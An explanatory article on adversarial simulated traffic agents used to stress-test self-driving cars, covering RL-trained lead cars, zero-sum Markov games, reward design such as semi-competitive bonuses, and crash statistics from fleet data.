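# Adversarial Traffic Agents for Stress-Testing Autonomous Vehicles

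## What is an adversarial traffic agent, and why test a self-driving car with one?

An adversarial traffic agent is a simulated road user, usually a car, that engineers train or instruct to make a self-driving car fail, most often by causing a collision. Engineers call the self-driving car under test the ego vehicle and every other road user in the simulation a non-player character (NPC), so an adversarial traffic agent is also called an adversarial NPC. The tests run in software, so a crash causes no injuries or damage, and engineers can replay it.

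A simple version uses two cars on a straight highway. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020), one neural network drove the rear car, following at a gap of two seconds, and a second network drove the lead car. The second network could not steer, but every 40 milliseconds it set how hard to accelerate or brake, within limits that kept its driving plausible. After several hundred drives, it had learned to speed up and slow down until the follower accelerated hard to close the gap, then brake as hard as the limits allowed. This worked because the follower kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even when the car ahead was already slowing.

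Earlier tests had not revealed this flaw. Two follower networks, one trained to imitate driving examples and one trained by trial and error, had each completed ten hours of scripted driving, including emergency manoeuvres, without a collision. The adversary caused 11,243 collisions, all but 16 with the imitation-trained network, which had appeared safer in the scripted tests.

The adversarial runs totaled more than 8,000 simulated hours, which explains part of that contrast. At speeds covered in the imitation-trained follower's training, the first collision took 563 drives on average, or up to 47 hours. But across all of those runs, including the clumsy early attempts, about one drive in five ended in a crash.

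The lead car can also cause a crash from the next lane. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019), an adversarial NPC starts in the left lane of a two-lane highway and merges right so that the ego vehicle hits it. The ego vehicle did so in 71% of episodes. Some of the NPC's merges broke traffic rules, but it also caused crashes without breaking any.

### Why ordinary driving yields few failures

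The obvious alternative is to drive many miles and study what goes wrong. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. At that rate, the whole record contains about three such crashes. About 180 crashes involved any reported injury, including those in which someone else was at fault. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers a separate study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes of the kind it counted per million miles, or one every 780,000 miles.

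Having only three serious crashes is good for passengers, but it gives engineers little to study. Those crashes also don't belong to one fixed system. In Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab pointed out that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so data from old miles may be about a car that no longer exists.

Ten years ago even the comparison with human drivers looked out of reach. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report of 2016, asked how many failure-free miles $n$ would show, with confidence $C$, that a vehicle gets through any given mile without failure with probability at least $R$:

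$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For that rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives 275 million miles. Google's fleet, from which Waymo grew, had driven 1.3 million. Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million, but the formula assumes that there are no deaths over that distance and that the vehicle stays the same. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

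A good crash record can also sit alongside a serious fault. On November 11, 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so a tally of crashes would hold no trace of these events. (An adversarial car would probably have missed the construction fault too, since the hazard was a closed road.)

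Rarity does a second kind of damage, to learning. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, wrote before the recent fleet figures, and their statement that such vehicles were well below human safety is out of date for Waymo. Their statistical argument does not depend on it. A learning algorithm improves a network by averaging a correction over many sampled moments of driving. Suppose only a fraction $\rho$ of those moments bears on safety. The others contribute nothing to the average correction, but they do contribute noise. Write $\sigma_1^2$ for the variance of the correction when the algorithm uses every moment, and $\sigma_2^2$ for the variance when it keeps only the critical ones and counts the rest as zero. Then

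$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\rho}$$

If one moment in a million is critical, the algorithm needs at least a million times as many samples for the same precision. This result assumes that non-critical moments are as noisy as critical ones, which Liu and Feng think is likely early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random. They add that the critical set must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also has to learn from the times it avoided a crash.

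An adversarial NPC is a way to raise $\rho$: it fills the simulated hours with moments that matter.

### The simulator and the planner

A driving simulator tracks the position and speed of every road user and updates them in small time steps. The data it sends the ego vehicle depends on which part of the vehicle the engineer wants to test. In a modular design, perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, prediction software estimates where those objects will go, and a planner chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed.

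A simulator can test a car's decisions without simulating its sensors by giving the planner the true positions of other road users. A crash then can't be caused by the camera missing a cyclist. The followers in the highway test, for example, received three or four numbers and no images. Testing perception takes more work because the simulator has to produce convincing sensor data.

Bad decisions have caused real crashes. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a Google self-driving car's collision with a bus during a lane change, which it attributes to a wrong assumption about how surrounding traffic would behave.

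The division does not hold for end-to-end autopilots, in which learned software does everything from processing sensor data to controlling the car. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four of these in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*. When one of them crashes, the cause may be an error in perception or in decision-making, and the crash alone does not show which.

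### How the lead car learned to cause crashes

The lead car in the highway test learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. The parts of reinforcement learning have standard names, and Kuutti and colleagues give a short example of each.

The **state** is the information the agent has at a given moment. Here it is four numbers: the follower's speed, its acceleration, the difference in speed between the two cars, and the time headway, which is the distance between them divided by the follower's speed. The **action** is what the agent does next, in this case an acceleration between −6 and 2 metres per second squared. The **policy** is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the neural network that represents this rule.

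The **reward** is the number the agent receives after each action. Kuutti and colleagues used one divided by the headway in seconds, capped at 100, so a two-second gap gave 0.5 per step and a 0.1-second gap gave 10. An **episode** is one complete attempt, here lasting five minutes, or less if the cars collided.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. This experiment used a discount of 0.99 per 40-millisecond step, so a reward loses half its weight in under three seconds, and the lead car was in effect optimising a few seconds ahead. A second network, the critic, estimated the future reward from each state. When an action turned out better than the critic's estimate, training made that action more likely.

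Nobody showed the lead car how to cause a collision, and it learned different methods in separate training runs. In one run, it alternated between high and low speeds. In another, it slowed both cars to a crawl, then accelerated away and braked when the follower came after it. The follower's network did not change during training. An opponent that doesn't change is called a frozen vehicle, and it lets the engineer treat the contest as a formal game with one side fixed.

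### The usual simulated driver

Most simulated traffic is far more docile. According to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, the popular simulators typically run other vehicles on simple rules or replay recorded paths. The traditional rule for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

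$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $b$ is the comfortable braking rate, $s_0$ is the gap at standstill, and $T$ is the preferred headway in seconds. On an empty road, the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car settles at $v_0$. In traffic, the car brakes once the actual gap falls well short of the desired gap $s^*$.

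If $s_0$ is 2 metres and $T$ is 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second behind an equally fast car has a desired gap of 32 metres. If it is closing at 10 metres per second, with $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 2, the desired gap rises to about 103 metres and the car starts braking much earlier. The imitation-trained follower in the highway test drove as though the closing-speed term were missing.

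The model is limited as test traffic because it accounts only for the car in front. An NPC driving ahead of the ego vehicle therefore does not react to it, and one driving behind reacts only to keep a safe distance. Rahmani and colleagues also note that such rules reproduce overall traffic patterns better than they reproduce the variety among individual drivers.

### Four sources of test traffic

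An engineer who wants harder tests can get them from recordings, from scripts, from a search over starting conditions, or from agents that learn.

**Replayed recordings** use paths that real people drove, but the recorded cars can't react when the ego vehicle does something the original car did not. If the ego vehicle brakes early, the recorded car behind it continues along its old path and hits it, and the crash is not evidence that the ego vehicle drove unsafely. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* that tests without this interaction can give a misleading picture of safety. Dangerous situations are also rare in recordings, and models that imitate recordings seldom produce them because most of their training examples show common behaviour.

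In **scripted manoeuvres**, the engineer decides in advance how hard the lead car brakes, for how long, and from what speed. The ten hours of scripted driving worked this way, with the numbers drawn at random. A script can include triggers, such as braking when the ego vehicle comes within a set distance, but it responds only to situations its writer thought of. The writer would have had to suspect the follower's flaw to script the drive that exposes it.

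**Searched starting conditions** are chosen before the test begins to make it difficult. The method of Li and colleagues places the ego vehicle near a junction where it must give way, a second car approaching at the speed limit, and a third standing still beyond the junction. It uses how quickly the ego vehicle can brake and accelerate to calculate distances that make the decision to stop or go as tight as possible while still leaving a safe choice. All four end-to-end autopilots showed safety problems in these tests, including accidents. The method's strength is that the ego vehicle could have avoided any crash that occurs. However, the approaching car holds its speed whatever the ego vehicle does.

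**Learned agents** observe the ego vehicle at every step and choose a new action each time. Researchers call this closed-loop behaviour, while an open-loop agent fixes its path at the start. The lead car's attack depended on closed-loop behaviour because it had to brake just as the follower was accelerating hard towards it, which happened at a different time in every drive. A recorded path could have matched that timing only by luck. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to ordinary surrounding cars by replacing their fixed rules with learned adversarial behaviour and training them against an ego vehicle that has already finished its own training.

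Learned agents cost more, because somebody has to train them, and their freedom allows them to drive in ways no person would.

### Finding a failure is not measuring a risk

Stanford AI Lab separates three goals an adversary may have: finding any sequence of events that leads to a failure (falsification), finding the most likely such sequence, and estimating how probable failure is overall. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats estimating the probability of failure as a separate technique from falsification. Because of this distinction, 11,243 collisions in 100,000 episodes should not be read as a crash rate of 11%.

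Falsification, unlike estimating the chance of failure, doesn't require knowing how often other road users behave in a given way. Let $X$ be one complete sequence of what the other road users do, and $p(X)$ its probability on real roads. The chance of failure is the sum of $p(X)$ over every $X$ that ends in a failure. Falsification needs only one such $X$, so it can ignore $p$. The highway test was falsification because it showed that the follower could fail and how. It did not measure how often a human driver would brake in that pattern. Adversarial traffic can help estimate crash rates, but only with a trustworthy model of $p(X)$ to weight the results.

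The same caution applies when the search finds no collisions. Against the follower trained by trial and error, the adversary found none in two of the four speed ranges. This is evidence that the vehicle is more robust, and it is better evidence than ten hours of scripted tests. But the search used only one learning algorithm, with five runs per range, and a better adversary might have found a collision.

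### Bad drivers and bad data

"Adversarial" has another common meaning in this field. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the adversary alters the data the ego vehicle receives instead of driving another vehicle. The data consists of 26 numbers that describe the motion of the ego vehicle and the six nearest vehicles. The adversary changes these numbers at a few chosen moments, up to a fixed number of attacks, and the ego vehicle then acts on wrong information about where the other vehicles are.

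An adversarial NPC does not corrupt the ego vehicle's data. When the NPC brakes ahead of the ego vehicle, the braking is real and the ego vehicle measures it as accurately as usual. A crash caused by the NPC therefore calls the ego vehicle's driving decisions into question, provided that a competent driver in its place could have avoided the collision. A crash under corrupted data is instead evidence about how well the vehicle tolerates false readings.

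## How does a zero-sum game against a fixed vehicle work?

In the highway test, only the lead car learned, while the follower's driving policy stayed fixed. Game theory covers the more general case in which both drivers can adapt, and it shows what an engineer gains and loses by keeping one policy fixed.

### Two drivers, one score

The usual model is the Markov game. Littman brought it to reinforcement learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), when the field's standard theory treated any other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Mathematicians already knew the model as stochastic games, with results going back to 1953, as Littman later acknowledged in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*.

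With one ego vehicle and one adversarial NPC, the game has these parts:

- a set of states $s$, such as the positions and speeds of both cars;
- a set of actions $a$ for the ego vehicle and another set $b$ for the NPC, which they choose at the same moment;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$, which gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next;
- a reward for each driver, $r_{\text{ego}}(s,a,b)$ and $r_{\text{adv}}(s,a,b)$;
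- a discount $\gamma$ on later rewards, at least 0 and below 1.

The game is zero-sum if, in every state and for every pair of actions,

$$r_{\text{adv}}(s,a,b) = -\,r_{\text{ego}}(s,a,b)$$

This is a strict condition. If a collision costs the ego vehicle 10 points, it must pay the adversary exactly 10, and if a second of smooth driving earns the vehicle half a point, it must cost the adversary half a point. A single score then describes the whole contest. Write $\pi$ for the ego vehicle's policy and $\mu$ for the adversary's:

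$$J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{\text{ego}}(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right]$$

The ego vehicle tries to raise $J$ and the adversary tries to lower it. An engineer designing the vehicle for the worst case would solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu}\;J(\pi,\mu)$$

The inner part of the minimax problem finds, for each possible ego policy, the adversary that hurts it most. The outer part picks the ego policy whose worst case is least bad. Littman judges a policy by its worst opponent because many games have no policy that does best against every opponent.

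An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player gains by changing its policy alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) restates the result that a zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one equilibrium. The max-min formula gives the equilibrium's value. Min-max gives the same value, so neither player loses anything by committing to its policy first, though that policy may have to be random. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always makes the same choice loses to an opponent who knows it, and the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probability.

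Cars have continuous speeds and positions, so the finite version of the theorem covers driving only after someone divides those quantities into steps.

### A braking game with four outcomes

A game that lasts a single step shows how far apart "worst case" and "usual case" can be. The ego vehicle approaches an NPC and either keeps its speed or slows down. At the same moment, the NPC either cruises or brakes. These invented numbers are the ego vehicle's payoffs, and the adversary receives the negative of each:

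| | NPC cruises | NPC brakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle keeps speed** | 1 | −10 |
| **Ego vehicle slows** | 0.4 | 0 |

If the ego vehicle always keeps its speed, the adversary gets −1 for cruising and 10 for braking, so its best response is to brake.

If both sides can adapt, the adversary does better by braking whatever the vehicle does, because braking also lowers the vehicle's payoff when it slows, from 0.4 to 0. Since the adversary will brake, the vehicle does better to slow, which earns 0 instead of −10. The equilibrium is therefore "slow, brake", with a value of 0. The max-min formula gives the same value, because the worst result is −10 for keeping speed and 0 for slowing, and 0 is the larger.

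But few real drivers brake at every encounter. If NPCs brake once in 1,000 encounters, keeping speed earns on average

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-10) = 0.989$$

and slowing earns $0.999 \times 0.4 + 0.001 \times 0 = 0.3996$. Keeping speed stays ahead until NPCs brake in about 5.7% of encounters, or one in 18. The equilibrium policy is therefore a poor way to drive in this traffic, although it is the right answer to the question that the max-min formula poses.

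The best response is more limited but more useful for testing. It is a form of falsification because it shows that a vehicle that keeps its speed can lose 10 points, but not how often that would happen.

### What freezing the vehicle does

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of a finished vehicle that will not change during the test. Its choice of action is now a property of the state, like friction, and it can be averaged away:

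$$P_0(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_{a}\pi_0(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

$$r_0(s,b)=-\sum_{a}\pi_0(a\mid s)\,r_{\text{ego}}(s,a,b)$$

The ego vehicle's action $a$ no longer appears on the left-hand sides. The remaining problem has states, one set of actions, a transition rule and a reward, so it is a Markov decision process, the single-agent problem that ordinary reinforcement learning solves. If the vehicle's software keeps a memory of past observations, the state must include that memory too.

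In practice, nobody computes these sums. The simulator runs the vehicle's software at every step, and the NPC receives the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that the adversary would have to learn by trial even if it knew the simulator's physics perfectly, because the vehicle inside $P_0$ is a black box. Because the adversary learns this way, testers need to run the vehicle's software but don't need to read its code.

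The adversary's task has shrunk from the full max-min problem to its inner half:

$$\min_{\mu}\;J(\pi_0,\mu)$$

The solution is a best response to $\pi_0$, but it need not be an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner trained against an opponent that always plays rock will learn to always play paper, which loses to scissors. Similarly, an NPC that has learned to exploit one vehicle's weakness may be harmless to another.

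Training also rarely finds the exact minimum. If a trained adversary $\hat\mu$ holds the vehicle to some score, then

$$\min_{\mu}J(\pi_0,\mu)\;\le\;J(\pi_0,\hat\mu)$$

so the true worst case is at least that bad and may be worse.

This reduction does not require the game to be zero-sum. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) uses it in a game where the two rewards are not opposites, fixing one player's policy so that the other faces a standard learning task. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) treat the ego vehicle as part of the environment and three surrounding cars as a single agent with a shared reward, so there is again only one learner.

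The game assumes that the vehicle's software is frozen. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Waymo changes its software constantly, so only each individual release is frozen. A best response to one release is little evidence of how the next will perform, so the test has to be rerun for each release.

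### From grid soccer to robots that fall over

Littman's 1994 experiments already included this kind of test. Two players moved on a four-by-five grid, and a player scored by carrying the ball into the opponent's goal. Littman trained one policy with ordinary Q-learning, a single-agent method, against another learner of the same design. It won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-built one. He then froze the policy and trained a "challenger" against it. The frozen policy won none of its roughly 1,200 games against the challenger.

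This happened because Q-learning produces policies that always take the same action in a given state, and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. Policies trained for the worst case did better, winning 35.0% and 37.5% of games against their own challengers. In theory they should have broken even, so they had not reached the equilibrium either.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) applied the zero-sum game to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Their adversary pushed simulated robots off balance, for instance by applying forces to both feet of a two-legged walker, and its reward was the negative of the robot's. Computing an equilibrium at every learning step would have taken far too long, because the time needed grows exponentially with the number of actions. They instead trained the robot for a while with the adversary frozen, then trained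 the adversary with the robot frozen, and kept alternating.

Each half of that cycle is a one-agent problem of the kind described above. Pinto and colleagues, however, used the adversary as a training partner to make a robot sturdier. On four of their five tasks, robots trained this way earned more reward on average than robots with ordinary training, even when nothing was pushing them. On the fifth, balancing a pendulum, the two did about equally well. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) also alternates updates between a driving agent and its adversary.

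Gleave and colleagues kept the victim frozen throughout, which is much closer to testing a finished car. Their victims were simulated humanoid robots that had learned to play soccer penalties, to wrestle, or to run past a blocker. Other researchers had trained them by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many.

In the blocking game, a normal opponent stopped the runner 47% of the time, while the adversary stopped it 86% of the time. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over or failed to get past.

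Two checks help explain this. An opponent that lay motionless and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of blocking games, so unfamiliar behavior alone did not beat the runner. When Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary had found body positions that made the runner's network choose bad actions.

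A short search found a failure that a billion steps of practice had missed, but Gleave and colleagues name a large obstacle for testers who want the same result with cars. Driving is partly cooperative, and in a cooperative game even the best possible policy may be exploitable. A runner that falls over in front of a prone blocker has made a mistake, because a competent runner would go round, whereas a car that someone rams from the side may have done nothing wrong.

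### A vehicle with no reward to negate

The zero-sum formula requires the vehicle's reward, $r_{\text{ego}}$, which many driving systems don't have. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested a vehicle that followed fixed rules such as "if the signal is red, then stop". Such a vehicle doesn't maximise a reward, and often a tester can observe only whether it failed. The adversary then gets a reward of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, which is very sparse. Wachi considers inventing a "virtual" reward for the vehicle but notes that one is often hard to define precisely.

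A written specification can replace the missing reward, so this approach works for a vehicle of any design. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, an NPC that has followed its own rules receives no reward until the end of the episode, when it receives one based on how strongly the ego vehicle violated its specification.

Having a real reward to negate can be worse than having none, because a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning is usually rewarded for speed and comfort as well as safety. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that an adversary that only lowers the total reward may target efficiency or comfort instead of causing collisions.

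In a zero-sum game, the adversary gains whatever the vehicle loses, so it can learn to block the vehicle instead of causing crashes. Suppose the vehicle earns 1 point per second for making progress and loses 10 in a crash, which also ends the drive, and 20 seconds remain. A crash now would leave it 30 points worse off. If an attempt to cause one succeeds a quarter of the time and otherwise doesn't affect the vehicle's score, it takes away 7.5 points on average. An NPC that boxes the vehicle in until time runs out takes away 20. To avoid rewarding this kind of blocking, Fan and colleagues, whose adversary alters the vehicle's data instead of driving a car, reward it only for collisions.

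### Guessing what the victim stands to lose

Rewarding the adversary only for collisions makes the reward sparse again. *VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tried to provide a signal between collisions by estimating how well the frozen vehicle is doing.

The quantity they estimate is the victim's value function $V^{v}(s)$, the total discounted reward that the victim can expect from state $s$ onwards. A low value marks a state in which the victim is in trouble, even if nothing has hit it yet. The adversary's objective is to maximise its own value minus the victim's:

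$$\max_{\mu}\;\big(V^{\alpha}(s)-V^{v}(s)\big)$$

Cai and colleagues assume that they can't see the victim's real reward, so they make one up. Their $\hat r^{v}$ is a weighted sum that credits the victim for reaching its goal and charges it for acceleration and for collisions. A neural network then learns $V^{v}$ by comparing successive predictions. Its value for the current state should equal the guessed reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next state, and training shrinks the squared gap:

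$$\Big(V^{v}(s_t)-\big[\hat r^{v}(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V^{v}(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)^2$$

In an exactly zero-sum game, this second network would be redundant because the victim's value would be the negative of the adversary's, making the objective twice the adversary's own value. The network's estimate can add information only because the guessed reward includes more than the crash signal.

VCAT also gives the adversary a curiosity bonus. One network is trained to predict the output of another, whose random weights stay fixed. The predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, and the size of the error is added to the reward, which pushes the adversary towards situations it has not yet tried.

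The tests used two cars at junctions. At a crossing without signals, an adversary with a standard learning algorithm caused crashes in 21.6% of episodes. Adding the value network raised this to 22.2%, well within the run-to-run spread, and adding curiosity as well raised it to 83.4%. For a left turn at signals, the corresponding crash rates were 2.2%, 3.5% and 46.0%. Cai and colleagues attribute the small effect of the value network on its own to errors in the guessed reward.

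The estimate of the victim's value, the part of VCAT that comes from game theory, had almost no effect by itself. It may still have helped indirectly, since the curiosity bonus takes its input from the value network's last hidden layer. Testing curiosity without the value network would settle this, but the experiment did not include that version.

### When the hardest push is always the best

A second weakness of the zero-sum reward is that it gives the adversary no incentive to hold back. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. The largest disturbance was almost always the adversary's best choice.

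Training suffered in three ways. Some cars became so cautious that they drove badly. Some failed early and settled into poor driving. Because the adversary always did the same thing, others learned to cope with that disturbance and little else.

For an adversary that drives a car, ramming is the equivalent of applying the largest disturbance. Chen and colleagues expected that negating the ego vehicle's reward would teach the surrounding cars to rush straight at it, so they added a penalty for breaking traffic rules. The lead car in the highway test could not ram anything, because it could not steer and the follower was behind it, so its reward did not need to discourage ramming.

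Ma and colleagues instead changed the reward. They call the result a semi-competitive game:

$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\,r_{\text{ego}}+r_c$$

The new term $r_c$ rewards the adversary for keeping its disturbances small. It adds 3 points when the disturbance to acceleration stays below its limit and another 3 when the disturbance to steering does. Early in training, the car drives so poorly that small and large disturbances do about equal harm, so the adversary scores higher by keeping them small and collecting the bonus. The difficulty rises as the car improves, because small disturbances stop working and the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to do harm.

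The same effect appears in the braking game. If the adversary gets 1 extra point whenever the NPC cruises, braking still scores higher against a vehicle that keeps its speed, by 10 to 0, but cruising now scores higher against a vehicle that slows, by 0.6 to 0. The adversary therefore attacks only the vehicle that has the weakness. "Slow, brake" is no longer an equilibrium, and in the new one the NPC brakes in only about 5.7% of encounters.

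In the lane-changing experiment, Ma and colleagues got good results only when they combined the semi-competitive reward with fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. The car trained this way had no failures when they froze it and trained a new adversary against it. Most of the other game-based methods did worse than ordinary training on both safety and efficiency across the tests.

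Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, had a similar problem with highway driving. They trained the follower to maximise the quantity that the lead car was minimising, and the follower became too cautious or lost its ability to drive in normal traffic. To counter this, they penalised the follower for straying too far from its original driving.

The problem is still a live one. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, start from the observation that an adversary without any restraint can increase the damage indefinitely by enlarging its disturbance. They replace the damage with a ratio:

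$$\frac{\text{accumulated cost to the controller}}{\text{accumulated squared size of the disturbance}}$$

A bigger push now helps the adversary only if the cost grows by a larger factor than the square of the push. The ratio has no weight to tune, unlike the bonus of 3, which Ma and colleagues chose after trying several values. On a simulated double pendulum, the ratio gave the lowest cost at every level of force tested, including one beyond the training range. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. Nobody has yet shown that it works for traffic, where it isn't obvious how to measure the "size" of a lane change.

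### Which systems meet the definition

"Zero-sum" is a common label in this field, and the rewards themselves show where it fits.

| System | What the adversary earns | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | Minus the robot's reward | Yes |
| Gleave and colleagues | Positive for a win, negative for a loss or tie | Yes, where ties can't happen |
| Ma and colleagues, first version | Minus the car's reward | Yes |
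| Ma and colleagues, second version | The same plus a bonus for restraint | No |
| Kuutti and colleagues, *ARC* | Minus what the follower gains, on one shared loss | Yes, until the follower's penalty comes in |
| Chen and colleagues | Minus the ego vehicle's reward, with a penalty for breaking rules | No |
| Wachi | A share of the credit for a failure, plus a reward for its own driving | No |
| Cai and colleagues | A crash reward, set against a guess at the victim's value | No |

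Like the last three, *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* does not describe a zero-sum game. Its adversary earns 1 if only the ego vehicle collides, 0.5 if both do, −1 if only the adversary does, and 0 otherwise. An adversary that crashes alone loses a point that the ego vehicle does not gain. The original highway test isn't zero-sum either, because the lead car earned more the closer the follower came, while the follower had learned by imitation and had no reward.

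The exactly zero-sum cases thus mostly involve robots and disturbances. Only the first form of *ARC* is zero-sum and includes other cars on the road, but it trains both cars together instead of testing a fixed one. Several of the other traffic systems explicitly reject the zero-sum assumption on the grounds that road users are not complete opponents.

Anyone can make a test against a frozen vehicle zero-sum on paper by defining the vehicle's reward as the negative of the adversary's. Because the vehicle isn't learning, this doesn't change its behaviour, and the adversary solves the same one-agent problem as before.

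The zero-sum label starts to matter when the vehicle also learns. The equality of max-min and min-max depends on the two rewards being exact opposites. Without that equality, Littman wrote in the retrospective, it is not clear that the game "can be meaningfully solved". Finding the failures of a single frozen vehicle doesn't require an equilibrium, but an engineer who trains both sides on rewards that only partly conflict can't count on training to settle on a useful result.

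## How is an ordinary driving agent turned into an aggressive one?

Engineers can make an ordinary driving agent aggressive by changing its reward and continuing to train it. The agent keeps its driving skill, and its first attempts at aggression look roughly like ordinary traffic. This reduces two problems with training a neural network from random weights. Such a network has to learn by trial and error how to stay in a lane and hold a speed before it can challenge the ego vehicle, and it may learn to ram before it learns to drive normally.

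Starting from an already trained network doesn't always shorten training. In *An Evolving Scenario Generation Method based on Dual-modal Driver Model*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a driver in three stages. The first stage started from random weights, and each later stage started from the network trained in the one before. The second and third stages began with much higher rewards than the first, but rewards in all three levelled off after about 60,000 training rounds. The comparison is rough because the driver was learning different things in each stage.

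The starting agent also has to drive well. In *RLFTSim* (2026), vehicles controlled by a pretrained traffic model had rear-end crashes, hit pedestrians and drove off the road until further reinforcement learning corrected the model. An adversary built on the uncorrected model would crash for reasons unrelated to the ego vehicle.

A network that starts out driving normally may stop doing so during training, because training can change its behavior as much as the new reward allows. Most of the methods below therefore keep part of the old reward.

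### A copy of the ego vehicle, one car ahead

Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, made their adversary from the ego vehicle. They used HighwayEnv, a simple driving simulator, with two cars on a two-lane highway. Once a second, each car chose to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Each car's network received eight numbers giving the position and velocity of both cars, along and across the road.

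They first trained the ego vehicle to drive behind a rule-based car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. Before rescaling, the ego vehicle's reward was up to 0.4 per step for speed and 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lane, with 1 subtracted for a collision. They repeated the training ten times and kept the vehicle that crashed least in tests. On average, the ten vehicles hit the rule-based car in about 1% of test episodes.

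Next they copied the chosen vehicle's weights into the car ahead and froze the ego vehicle. The copy could drive immediately because both cars had the same actions and inputs, with a car's own motion always listed first. However, the original had learned to drive behind another car, and the copy now had to drive in front of one.

Then they altered the copy's reward. They set the collision penalty to zero and kept the rewards for speed and lane. To these they added a term for closing in. Write $\Delta v_x$ for the lead car's forward speed minus the ego vehicle's, $\Delta v_y$ for the same difference sideways, and $d$ for the distance between the cars in metres:

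$$R_{\text{diff}}=\begin{cases}-\Delta v_x-0.01 & \text{if } \Delta v_x>0\\[2pt] -|\Delta v_y|/3 & \text{if } \Delta v_y\neq 0\\[2pt] 1/(1+d) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A lead car loses 5.01 points per step if it pulls away at 5 metres per second. If it lets the ego vehicle close in, it earns 0.2 points at a distance of 4 metres and 0.5 at 1 metre. Changing lanes is penalised because cars in different lanes can't have a rear-end collision, but the penalty is small enough that the adversary can still move into the ego vehicle's lane.

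Doreste and colleagues gave the adversary a collision bonus equal to a tenth of the driving reward it had collected so far, plus a tenth of the closing-in reward if that reward had stayed positive throughout. They avoided a large fixed bonus because rare, large rewards can disrupt training. They also ended the episode as soon as the ego vehicle overtook the adversary, so the adversary couldn't learn to hit it from behind.

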